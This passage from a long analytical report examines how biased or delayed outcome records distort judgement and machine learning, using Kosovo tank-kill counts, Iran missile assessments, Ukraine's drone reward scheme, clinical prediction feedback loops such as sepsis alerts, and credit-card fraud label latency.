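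So the dispute was over the other 67. In Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), John Barry of *Newsweek* argued with Stephen Aubin, who had written the magazine's reply. Both accepted that 55% of all the strikes NATO had validated, on every kind of vehicle, rested on the pilot's report and one other source. Barry added that in just over four in ten of those cases, the other source was a flash detected by a satellite's infrared sensors. If he was right, then in more than a fifth of the validated strikes, the only support for the pilot's report was evidence that a bomb had exploded. Aubin replied that the general in charge regarded the cases with one other source as the "definitive" ones, because that source was strong enough to remove all doubt. Aubin did not discuss the flashes, and it is hard to see how a flash could remove all doubt, though a clear video might.

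Barry and Aubin also disagreed about how NATO had reached 93. Barry wrote that the analysts could support only 77 tanks until, at the end, they reclassified 16 repeat hits as separate kills. Aubin wrote that the 77 were additional to the 26 wrecks, and that removing ten double-counted tanks left 93. Both calculations give the same total, so it can't show who was right. There is some evidence that the rules about duplicates were strict. *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), whose author had worked on the Air Force's analysis as a consultant, reports that the team logged any claim within two nautical miles of another vehicle strike as a repeat.

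Barry and Aubin gave figures for guided weapons that seem to conflict. Barry said that NATO aimed 956 munitions at tanks and that only 40 of them were guided. Aubin said that the Air Force credited guided weapons with 81.7% of its tank kills, or 76 of the 93, which would be nearly two kills per guided weapon. Either one of the figures is wrong or they cover different sets of strikes. A planner choosing a weapon to use against a hidden tank, or a model trained to advise that planner, would draw quite different conclusions from the two.

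### Where the missing tanks went

If bombs had destroyed or badly damaged 67 more vehicles, someone must have taken them away. The Air Force side considered this obvious, because armies routinely clear damaged equipment from a battlefield. According to *True Blue*, the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters, and the Air Force general who led the assessment showed video of vehicles hauling equipment away under tarpaulins. Barry answered that the Yugoslav army had no heavy lifting gear in Kosovo, and that the team had looked for drag marks and debris in the craters and found neither.

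Nardulli and colleagues side mostly with the sceptics. They also report that the team found no drag marks, and they doubt that Yugoslav troops would have risked air attack to recover vehicles that were beyond repair. The units that left Kosovo in June looked to be in good order, with plenty of undamaged equipment. Still, they call the extent of the damage "uncertain", though they think it unlikely that many vehicles were destroyed outright.

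Another source is the declaration of heavy weapons that Yugoslavia made every January under an arms-control agreement. Between 1999 and 2000, its declared tanks fell by nine, from 1,025 to 1,016, and the only type of self-propelled gun listed fell by one, from 83 to 82. Nardulli and colleagues treat these figures warily, since a government can replace losses or misreport them. The NATO team had found 14 dead tanks and 12 dead self-propelled guns, more than the declared declines. If the list covers the same kinds of vehicle, Yugoslavia either left out losses or counted replacements, so the declarations can't serve as the true count of losses.

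Nearly everyone who produced a number had a stake in it. The Yugoslav general who admitted to 13 lost tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, when NATO had lost two to enemy fire. *True Blue* openly connects the tank count to an argument in the Pentagon between the Army and the Air Force over whether aircraft alone could stop a ground force. Barry quoted Clark as telling the Air Force's commander in Europe that he could not go to NATO's political leaders and admit "we made a mistake". Aubin denied that anyone had suppressed anything and listed the offices that had received the draft. The quotation suggests pressure to keep the figure high, but not that anyone falsified it, and NATO later cut its figure from 110 to 93.

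An honest witness could also be wrong for years. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes returning in 2010 to six places he had attacked as the pilot of an A-10, a ground-attack aircraft. Local people confirmed his reports where he had seen the target himself, but on one strike he had only inferred it. In a village where intelligence had placed Serbian armour, he had noticed muddy tracks running to a long metal building from earth banks of the kind that shelter tanks. The day before, a drone had shown vehicles being hidden in a similar building. He bombed the long metal building, and it burned with the same yellowish-green smoke that other pilots had reported from the earlier one.

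The family who owned the farm told Haun that tanks had been there but had left the day before the strike. The couple who had stayed behind had then moved in their tractor, their car and 60 sheep. Every clue he had relied on was accurate but a day old, and he had counted the strike as a success for over a decade. His sample is small, he calls it anecdotal, and he could visit only sites near main roads. A-10 pilots were better trained than most to recognise vehicles, which suggests that other crews, if anything, made this kind of mistake more often.

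Haun also reports that, of the vehicles and guns he had hit, only the wrecks from the last days of the war were still there afterwards. If this was generally true, the ground survey missed early successes far more often than late ones. A model trained on the wreck count would learn that strikes worked in June but not in April, partly because the Serbs had more time to remove the wrecks from April.

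His more basic objection is that the tank count was the wrong proxy. A frightened army hides its tanks, so a low count may mean that the attacks were ineffective or the threat of them was very effective. He thinks the air attacks on ground forces in Kosovo failed, but for a reason no tank count could reveal. Serbian troops left their armour under cover and used cars they had taken from Albanians to carry on expelling people.

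### Iran's missiles in 2026

The same kind of argument has returned in the current war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) recounts that President Trump called Iran "very much destroyed and, even, obliterated" that day. On 9 March he said that its missiles were "down to a scatter". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told reporters that month that the missile and drone programmes were being "overwhelmingly destroyed". American officials came to disagree over that description, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

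US intelligence agencies had concluded otherwise. In early April, citing three sources who described classified assessments, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that about half of Iran's missile launchers and about half of its drone capability were intact after five weeks of bombing. Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* reports further assessments that Iran still had about 70% of both its mobile launchers and its pre-war missiles.

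Israel's claim in March was much more restrained than the American speeches. Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about 60% of an estimated 470 launchers, according to QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still*, a repost of an Israeli news report. That would leave about 188. If the other two estimates, that half or 70% survived, used the same starting figure, 235 or 329 launchers would remain. Even the lowest figure is far from "nothing left in a military sense", as the president put it on 9 March.

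Much of the gap between the estimates may come from how people define a surviving launcher. CNN's sources warned that the half they counted as surviving might include launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed. Hegseth called the programme "functionally destroyed". Officials quoted in *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited by The Daily Beast, agreed that more than half the launchers were destroyed, damaged or trapped underground, but said many could be repaired. A launcher under a collapsed tunnel entrance is useless that night but may be firing a month later. An analyst can therefore be right to record it as "disabled", and the record can still be wrong by the time someone trains a model on it. This seems to have happened on a large scale, since The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* reports that Iran had regained access to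 roughly 90% of its underground missile sites.

By November the comparison was even harder to make. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a US estimate that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) notes that officials had low confidence in the estimate because they could not track exactly what was ready or in storage. A former Pentagon official told the *Journal* that even the lower figure is more than half of what Iran was thought to have before the war. But Iran has also been building missiles, mostly from parts it had stockpiled, according to Ben Ari (2026) on the Israeli news site ynet. Because the November stock includes missiles built since the bombing, subtracting it from the pre-war total does not show how many the strikes destroyed.

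Iran may also have used decoys, as Yugoslavia did, but officials attributed the gap to burial, repair and rebuilding. It is not publicly known how many strikes hit decoys. There is no equivalent of the Kosovo survey because no outside team has been able to inspect the sites on foot. The lower estimates come from anonymous officials describing secret documents, who may have had their own reasons for talking. Even so, several assessments over many months contradict the claim of near-total destruction, and Israel broadly shares the November estimate.

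If an American system were learning from this war, however, it would presumably use the assessments of individual strikes rather than the defence secretary's speeches. Those assessments are secret. They may be much more careful than the speeches, or they may have the same bias. Evidence about how individual reports go wrong under pressure comes from a different war.

### When a confirmed kill buys equipment

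Ukraine rewards its drone units under a scheme called e-points. A unit submits video of a strike, reviewers check it, and a confirmed hit earns points that the unit can exchange for drones and other equipment. Officials assign more points to the targets they most want destroyed. On the scale in use in 2025, a unit earned 40 points if reviewers judged a tank destroyed and 20 if they judged it damaged.

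The scheme gives units a reason to hit important targets and film the strikes, and the video is usually much better evidence than a pilot had in 1999. It also gives them a reason to exaggerate what they hit. Mykhailo Fedorov, whose ministry ran the scheme, said in 2025 that raising the reward for killing a soldier from two points to six had doubled the number killed within a month. He offered this as proof that incentives work. It may be, but the confirmed total is a count of approved videos, so it would also have risen if units had begun filming kills they were already making, or if more false claims were being approved.

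In December 2024, reviewers found that some submissions repeated earlier claims and others reported kills that had not happened. The penalty was 300 points, and cross-checking of claims followed. Both kinds of false claim also occurred in Kosovo, where crews made 19 duplicate claims for tanks and self-propelled guns, as far as anyone knows without intending to deceive. But a drone unit's false claims are exploitable errors, because each one that passes review earns points.

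Whether a deduction of that size discourages cheating depends on how often reviewers notice. If a false claim for a tank earns 40 points when it passes and loses 300 when it is caught, cheating gains points on average as long as reviewers catch fewer than about 12% of false claims. At that rate, 88 gains of 40 points roughly balance 12 losses of 300. If the 300 points covered a whole batch of false claims, the penalty per claim was smaller and reviewers would have to catch a larger share to deter cheating. Cross-checking raises the chance of detection, and comparing each new video with earlier ones should be particularly good at finding repeats.

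The case does not show how common false claims are, because it covers only the ones reviewers caught. Those they missed are recorded as successes. A video alleging much wider fraud in the scheme circulated, but it was a Russian fabrication. An enemy can evidently gain by persuading people that a sound record is false, as well as by planting decoys that make it false. Without the video, there is only one confirmed case, which is not enough to estimate an error rate.

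### From the strike report to the model

Ukraine is also where the path of data from the battlefield to AI is easiest to trace. Its forces use Delta, software that combines drone video, reports and enemy positions on a shared digital map. In March 2026 the government opened battlefield data for training AI models, and Avengers Labs is part of that work. Avengers was already the name of Ukrainian software that detects enemy vehicles in video from drones and cameras.

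False kill claims in Ukraine don't necessarily mislead an AI model that finds vehicles, because the model learns from labels for what an object is, whereas e-points reviewers decide what happened to it. Suppose a unit damages a tank and submits a clip claiming to have destroyed it. The label "tank" on a frame from that clip is still correct, and a model can learn from it what a tank looks like. A clip that enters the training set twice also does little harm, because it only gives that one tank somewhat more weight than it deserves.

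Decoys can also make object labels wrong. A good decoy looks like a tank to both the pilot and the person labelling the image, so the model learns to identify decoys as tanks. The mistake may be discovered only when someone attacks. Haun explains that pilots over Kosovo often bombed whatever they found and concluded that a target which vanished when struck had probably been a decoy. The result of such a strike can correct the object label. But if a unit has an incentive to record a destroyed decoy as a destroyed tank, the correction is lost, and inflated reports could still affect a recognition model, though in a more limited way.

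Labels for whether a target was destroyed would matter directly to other kinds of system, such as one that recommends weapons, ranks targets by the chance of success, or assesses damage from images. Suppose two weapons each destroy their target in 40 strikes out of 100. One films its flight until impact, and reviewers judge its results correctly. The other explodes in 90 strikes out of 100, and reviewers have only the flash to go on, so they count every explosion as a destroyed target. The records then show success rates of 40% and 90%, and a system trained on them will recommend the second weapon even though the two are equally effective. The example is invented, but if Barry was right about the satellite flashes, NATO's count contained errors of this kind.

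A rule that required clear video would err in the other direction. It would credit the filmed weapon with its 40 successes and the other with none, and a system trained on those records would favour weapons with better cameras. A commander could reasonably want both rules for different purposes, the strict one to avoid exaggerated claims and the loose one to avoid wasting bombs on tanks already destroyed. Neither rule produces records that can safely be used to compare weapons unless someone also independently determines the results of a sample of strikes.

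No public evidence shows that inflated strike reports have degraded an AI model. The Kosovo dispute predates such systems. Official claims about the strikes on Iran were inflated, but nothing public shows that anyone trained a model on assessments of those strikes. Ukraine has a reward scheme with at least one confirmed case of false claims, and a large body of battlefield data for training models, but no public information links the scheme reviewers' verdicts to the labels the models learn from. Military secrecy would also hide a degraded model if there were one, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

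There is better evidence that strike reports influence people and institutions. Haun believed the strike report about the barn for eleven years. *True Blue* also mentions that Pentagon planning for advanced munitions depends partly on simulations of how well air attacks work against ground forces. These simulations need a strike success rate, and the available figures for tanks in Kosovo ranged from 14% to 100%. There is no record of whether any of these figures was used, but a wrong one could have influenced what the military bought, even without machine learning.

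## What does a clinical model learn when care, coding and timing distort the recorded outcome?

Hospitals usually know far more about what happened to their patients than air forces know about their targets. Nurses take readings day and night, laboratories keep their results, and a death is hard to miss. But doctors treat patients between the prediction and the outcome, and treatment can change the outcome, so even an accurate record can mislead a model.

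Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag ward patients who are likely to deteriorate within a day. Doctors give every flagged patient extra treatment, which reduces the share who deteriorate from 40% to 10%. Unflagged patients get ordinary care, and 15% of them deteriorate. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes without including who received the extra treatment, the new version will learn that the old danger signs go with a lower risk, and will rank the flagged patients as safer than the unflagged ones.

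If doctors trust the new version and stop the extra treatment, 40 in every 100 of these patients will deteriorate instead of 10. The next file will record this, and a third version trained on it will flag them again. A hospital that retrained only on its latest records each time could alternate between flagging and not flagging these patients indefinitely. Pooling equal numbers of patients from both periods would give a recorded risk of 25%, which is high enough to restore the flag but still below the 40% risk without extra treatment.

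The file also makes the alerts look worse than they are. Of every 100 flagged patients, 90 did not deteriorate, but 30 of those stayed well because of the treatment, and a manager might wrongly count them as false alarms. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk, and this apparent error grows as treatment becomes more effective.

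Adding treatment as a model feature helps only if some flagged patients went untreated. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. In ordinary records, the flagged patients whom doctors left untreated may well be those who looked healthier at the bedside. Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression.

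### When a prediction makes itself come true

A prediction can also change care in a way that confirms it. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. The same happens to similar patients over the next five years. When the hospital retrains the model on records from those years, the predicted chance of survival for such patients falls to zero.

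This mistake is harder to correct than the one on the ward, where withdrawing the treatment exposed the error by causing many patients to deteriorate. Transplant patients no longer receive ECMO, so the records can never include one whom ECMO saved. Even if the technology improved enough to save a third of them, the model would still predict that they would all die.

Even a correct prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether it was correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some predictions change how an outcome comes about but not whether it occurs. A patient might have died with or without ECMO, but once doctors withhold it, the death can't show whether they were right. Doctors had this problem long before AI. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients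 who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. Both methods require a hospital to know which decisions the predictions influenced.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the self-confirming loop with 31,269 real intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. The researchers trained a model to predict death and applied it to a new batch of patients. Whenever it predicted death for someone who had survived, they changed the record to a death, as if doctors had believed the model and switched the patient to palliative care. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. Only false alarms changed the records, because a patient who was going to die regardless of care would still die if the model predicted survival.

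The researchers set the model's threshold to give false alarms for 20% of survivors at the start, and reset it after every update to aim for the same rate. The false-alarm rate still kept climbing on a separate set of patients with unaltered records. With a simple model, this rise did not show up in the usual measure of accuracy, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who dies above a randomly chosen survivor. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and that order hardly changed while more and more survivors crossed the threshold.

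A random forest, a more flexible type of model, did lose AUC. It performed worse when it was retrained every year on altered records than when it was never updated, and best when it was retrained on unaltered records. So a hospital can't know whether retraining will help unless it knows which kind of records it has.

The size of the effect depends on extreme assumptions. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive without the model. If the model raised false alarms for 20% of those 900 and doctors always followed it, the first round would add 180 deaths. The death rate would rise from 10% to 28%, and the model would have caused nearly two thirds of the recorded deaths. A real hospital would surely notice. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, and the false-alarm rate rose much more slowly when simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time.

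The same team named this process "error amplification" in a second paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). Their definition covers errors that enter the labels and grow through retraining. It excludes outcomes that treatment prevented, as on the ward, because in those cases the original prediction was right and the remedy is different.

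The team tested neural networks of different sizes on the hospital data. When the initial false-alarm rate was 10%, size made no clear difference. At 20%, the largest network deteriorated much faster than the simplest model because it had more capacity to fit the altered labels. Standard techniques that discourage a network from fitting every detail slowed the decline considerably. On a separate set of income data, frequent retraining did little extra harm when the team kept all the old records, but more when they discarded old records as new ones came in. Hospitals often have good reasons to prefer recent data, since treatments and patients change, but the oldest records may be the only ones the model has not influenced.

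On the income data, three methods for finding wrong labels all did better than chance when the errors were random, but the errors the model had introduced were harder to find. On data about credit risk, none of the methods found the model's own errors more often than chance. The model alters a label only where it already predicts the altered label, so the wrong labels fit the patterns it has learned. The best remedy in the hospital simulation was retraining the model without any of the patients it had flagged, which also discarded many correct labels.

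A hospital can't discover this problem in a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions that doctors don't see. Those predictions don't affect care, so they can't alter outcomes.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated the opposite loop, in which doctors act on a warning and prevent the outcome. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston, and varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. They set each model's threshold to catch 90% of the patients who would have the outcome, then measured specificity, the share of the other patients whom the model did not flag.

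After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. Models could also damage one another. When the team simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, and then trained a new model to predict death from the resulting records, the new model lost 8% to 15%. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records contained patients who had looked very ill but survived. When two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid called this a "model-eat-model world" in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

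The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on the doctors' behaviour and on the treatment, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital rarely knows these in advance. They found no updating method that worked in every case. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that they recommended that developers simulate their updating strategy at each hospital, and that hospitals record when and how predictions influence care.

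### How an accurate model can do harm

A model can harm patients without being retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can maintain or even improve its accuracy while its use makes patients worse off.

In their example, a hospital wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy that won't help them, so it builds a model to predict who will live for six months and gives radiotherapy only to those patients. The model learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

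Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow-growing group, but without it only 20 of the fast-growing group survive that long. After the hospital adopts the model and stops giving the fast-growing group radiotherapy, 20 more people die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the groups has widened.

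The ward model has the opposite problem. With 100 patients in each group, its AUC would fall from 0.66 to 0.44 while doctors prevented 30 deteriorations. A hospital that judged both models by AUC would keep the harmful model and scrap this useful one. A minimum-accuracy rule, like the one that stopped the corrupted sepsis model earlier, would have the same result.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting. The model divides patients into two groups, and doctors treated either everyone or nobody before the hospital adopted it. Adopting the model changes care for only one group, so any change in AUC must come from that group.

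| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | The model did harm | The model did good |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | The model did good | The model did harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | The model did good | The model did harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | The model did harm | The model did good |

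The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the ward model in the last. In numerical experiments, harmful uses of a model sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatments were not unusually strong.

Checking a model's calibration does not solve the problem. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that 40% of patients given a 40% risk have the outcome. The ward model was calibrated until doctors began to act on it, after which only 10% of the patients it gave a 40% risk deteriorated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference.

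The proofs assume a single deployment, no retraining, and the same mix of patients before and after. Few hospitals treated everyone or nobody before they bought a model, so most managers can't look up their own case in the table. The proofs still show that accuracy after deployment cannot be the test of whether a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators still plan to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance. They recommend comparing patients' outcomes instead, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model.

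### When cost or a diagnosis code stands in for illness

Some labels would be wrong even if nobody acted on the model's predictions. Many American health systems use algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study led by Ziad Obermeyer, examined one that affected millions of people. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

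The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is attractive because it sums up many health needs in one number, is available in many datasets, and needs no cleaning. But people with poorer access to care cost less when they are equally ill, and in the United States this is true of Black patients more often than white patients. Even if the bills are accurate, an algorithm that predicted them perfectly would still miss people who needed help. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to the study. This is an estimate of who would qualify, not of how much their health would improve. The remedy here is to choose a different label, such as a measure of illness.

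Money may also influence diagnosis codes, even though they look like a more direct measure of illness. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount to cover older and disabled Americans, with higher payments for people who have more serious recorded diagnoses. The higher payments are meant to stop insurers from avoiding sick people, but they also reward insurers for finding and recording every condition that raises the payment. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in March 2025 that more intensive coding would add about $40 billion to that year's payments. The government has since finished phasing in a formula that excludes many of the codes involved, so the figure for 2026 should be lower.

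The estimate compares private plans with traditional Medicare, where many doctors have less reason to record every condition. Part of the gap may be illness that goes unrecorded in traditional Medicare. A model trained on both kinds of records would learn apparent differences between patients that partly reflect how doctors and plans are paid, whichever records are more accurate.

Extra codes can also make a disease look milder. Suppose 100 people have serious heart failure and 20 of them die within a year. An insurer then records heart failure in another 50 people who have a very mild form or none at all, and two of them die within a year. The recorded death rate falls from 20% to about 15%. A model trained on these records will underestimate the danger to someone who is seriously ill. Any care programme the insurer started at the same time will appear to have saved lives. The payment estimate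 measures money, so it does not show how far coding has misled any clinical model in use.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

The best evidence from models in daily use concerns sepsis, where the timing of the label matters as much as its accuracy. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model meant to warn of sepsis before it developed, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Doctors often suspect sepsis and begin treatment before the patient meets the formal criteria. Testing the model by whether its score rose before the criteria were met can therefore count an alert as a success even if doctors were already treating the patient for sepsis.

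*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The study identified the first sign that doctors were acting on a suspicion of sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, that sign came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

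| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its apparent ability to predict the illness came partly from doctors who had already recognised it. Kamran and colleagues compare this to looking over a clinician's shoulder. An American quality measure may widen the gap by encouraging hospitals to treat patients before they meet the criteria.

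Part of the drop occurs because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. To separate the two causes, the researchers built a simple model that left out doctors' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUC also fell, but only from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis may have had more time to reach a high one. Epic's AUC of 0.47 is therefore better read as a sign that the model gave no useful warning than as evidence that it was worse than guessing.

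The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside the Michigan study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median warning time was zero minutes, and the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests whose AUCs ranged widely, from 0.47 to 0.83.

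Epic released a second version in 2022, and it performs much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. The second version therefore seems to provide early warning, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

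The sepsis label depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient's organs were failing and doctors suspected an infection. They inferred suspicion from an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis did not count. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for someone whose kidneys are failing for another reason. The patient now meets the definition, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the model's accuracy.

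They note, as reassurance, that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The first point is less reassuring than it seems, because alerts can also prevent sepsis labels. If early antibiotics prevent organ failure, a patient with a real infection never meets the definition of sepsis. Alerts could therefore create some labels and prevent others, leaving the overall rate unchanged while changing which patients were labeled.

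### What hospitals have seen so far

The errors from cost and from the timing of sepsis alerts were found in real systems and patients, but the evidence for error amplification and for the damage from retraining on averted outcomes comes from simulations. These simulations combined real hospital records with invented responses from doctors. None of the hospital studies described here followed a model through several retrainings and showed that its influence on care had made the model worse.

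Hospitals have seen models fail for related reasons. ACP Internist mentions a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, when a change in patients altered the pattern of alerts. But that change would have caused the failure even if no doctor had ever acted on an alert.

The lack of a documented case is not very reassuring. Many medical models are locked and so cannot learn from their own effects, but hospitals that do retrain seldom have a record of which decisions a prediction influenced. Some of the conditions for a loop already exist. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's second version. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had previously used alerts from the first version, and all four adjusted the second to their own past records before switching it on. If those records overlapped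 with the earlier alerts, which Wong and colleagues do not specify, the new model learned partly from care that the old one had influenced.

This may not have done much harm. The second version beat the first at every site, and a model can learn from some distorted labels and still improve on a poor predecessor. But the comparison was slightly uneven because doctors saw the second version's alerts while the first ran silently, so only the second could prompt the orders that later counted as sepsis. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

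## What does a fraud detector learn from labels that arrive late or never?

A company that screens card payments investigates only a tiny fraction of them and assumes the rest are genuine unless somebody complains, whereas a hospital eventually records an outcome for nearly every patient it treats. A false negative in the company's records is a fraud labeled as a genuine payment.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a payment gets its label. Automatic checks first refuse payments with a wrong PIN, an empty account or some other obvious warning sign. The rest go through, and a model then compares each one with the cardholder's habits, such as her average spending and the place of her last purchase, and scores its risk of fraud. The highest-scoring payments become alerts. Investigators phone the cardholders, record each payment as "fraudulent"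 or "genuine", and block any card that a thief has used. They usually check the card's other recent payments too, so one call can produce several labels.

Investigators have time to call about only a few payments a day. For all other payments, the label depends on the cardholder, who may notice a strange charge weeks later and dispute it. If no dispute arrives within a set period, the company labels the payment as genuine and trains the next model on it. A theft that nobody noticed therefore gets the same label as an honest purchase.

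### Training before the disputes arrive

Verification latency is the time between a payment and its label. Suppose 1,000 frauds get past the automatic checks, and investigators and cardholders report 300 of them within a week. If the company then retrains its model and treats every unreported payment as genuine, the model learns from the other 700 frauds as examples of legitimate purchases.

Some frauds come to light much sooner than others, which can put payments in the wrong order of risk. If every fraud had the same chance of coming to light within the week, the errors would be random and the order would stay right. Suppose half of the 1,000 frauds are large purchases, and people report 50% of them within the week. The other half are small charges, and people report 10% of them. The total reported is still 300. If thieves made 1% of all large purchases and 2% of all small charges, the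 file will show fraud rates of 0.5% and 0.2%. The model will rank small charges as safer even though they are twice as risky.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the label delay in a working system. The company blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud, so a model that updated daily could easily receive several payments from a stolen card before it received a label for any of them. These figures cover only frauds that somebody eventually found, so they don't measure how many are never found and stay labelled as genuine.

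Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate but also older, and both thieves and honest customers change their habits. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured, among other things, how much a company loses by learning from old labels. Online advertisers, whose customers may buy days or weeks after clicking, model the delay statistically instead.

### Investigating only what looks suspicious

The study used 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders, from 136 days in 2013–14 and 296 days in 2014–15. About 0.2% were fraudulent. Each day of the simulation, a model ranked the payments and received the labels for the 100 cards it ranked most suspicious, as if investigators had phoned their owners. All other labels arrived after a fixed delay. The study measured success by how many of the 100 cards had been used by a thief.

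These are the results when the delay was 15 days:

| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels and late labels, in two separate models with averaged scores | 38 | 38 |
| Investigators' labels only | 35 | 36 |
| Correct labels for every payment of the last 15 days, which no company could have | 27 | 31 |
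| Investigators' labels and late labels, pooled in one model | 25 | 25 |
| Late labels only | 24 | 24 |
| Late labels only, with no retraining after the start | 20 | 23 |

Because of the delay, a model that relied on late labels did worse than one that knew every recent label, by three cards in the first period and seven in the second. In the second period, daily retraining on late labels was hardly better than not retraining.

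The larger effect comes from how the company uses its investigators' labels. Pooling them with the late labels wasted most of their value, because ordinary purchases far outnumbered the few payments that investigators had checked. Training a separate model on each set of labels and averaging the scores gave the checked payments half the weight. The advantage over pooling was similar with a seven-day delay, at 37 cards against 25 in the second period and 35 against 22 in the first.

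Investigators' labels are a badly biased sample because they cover only payments that the current model had already flagged. But a model can learn from them how fraud differs from honest payments that look like fraud, which is the distinction that matters at the top of the list. They are a poor guide to the rest of the list. With the seven-day delay, the model trained only on investigators' labels had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 over all payments, compared with 0.96 for the model that had every recent label.

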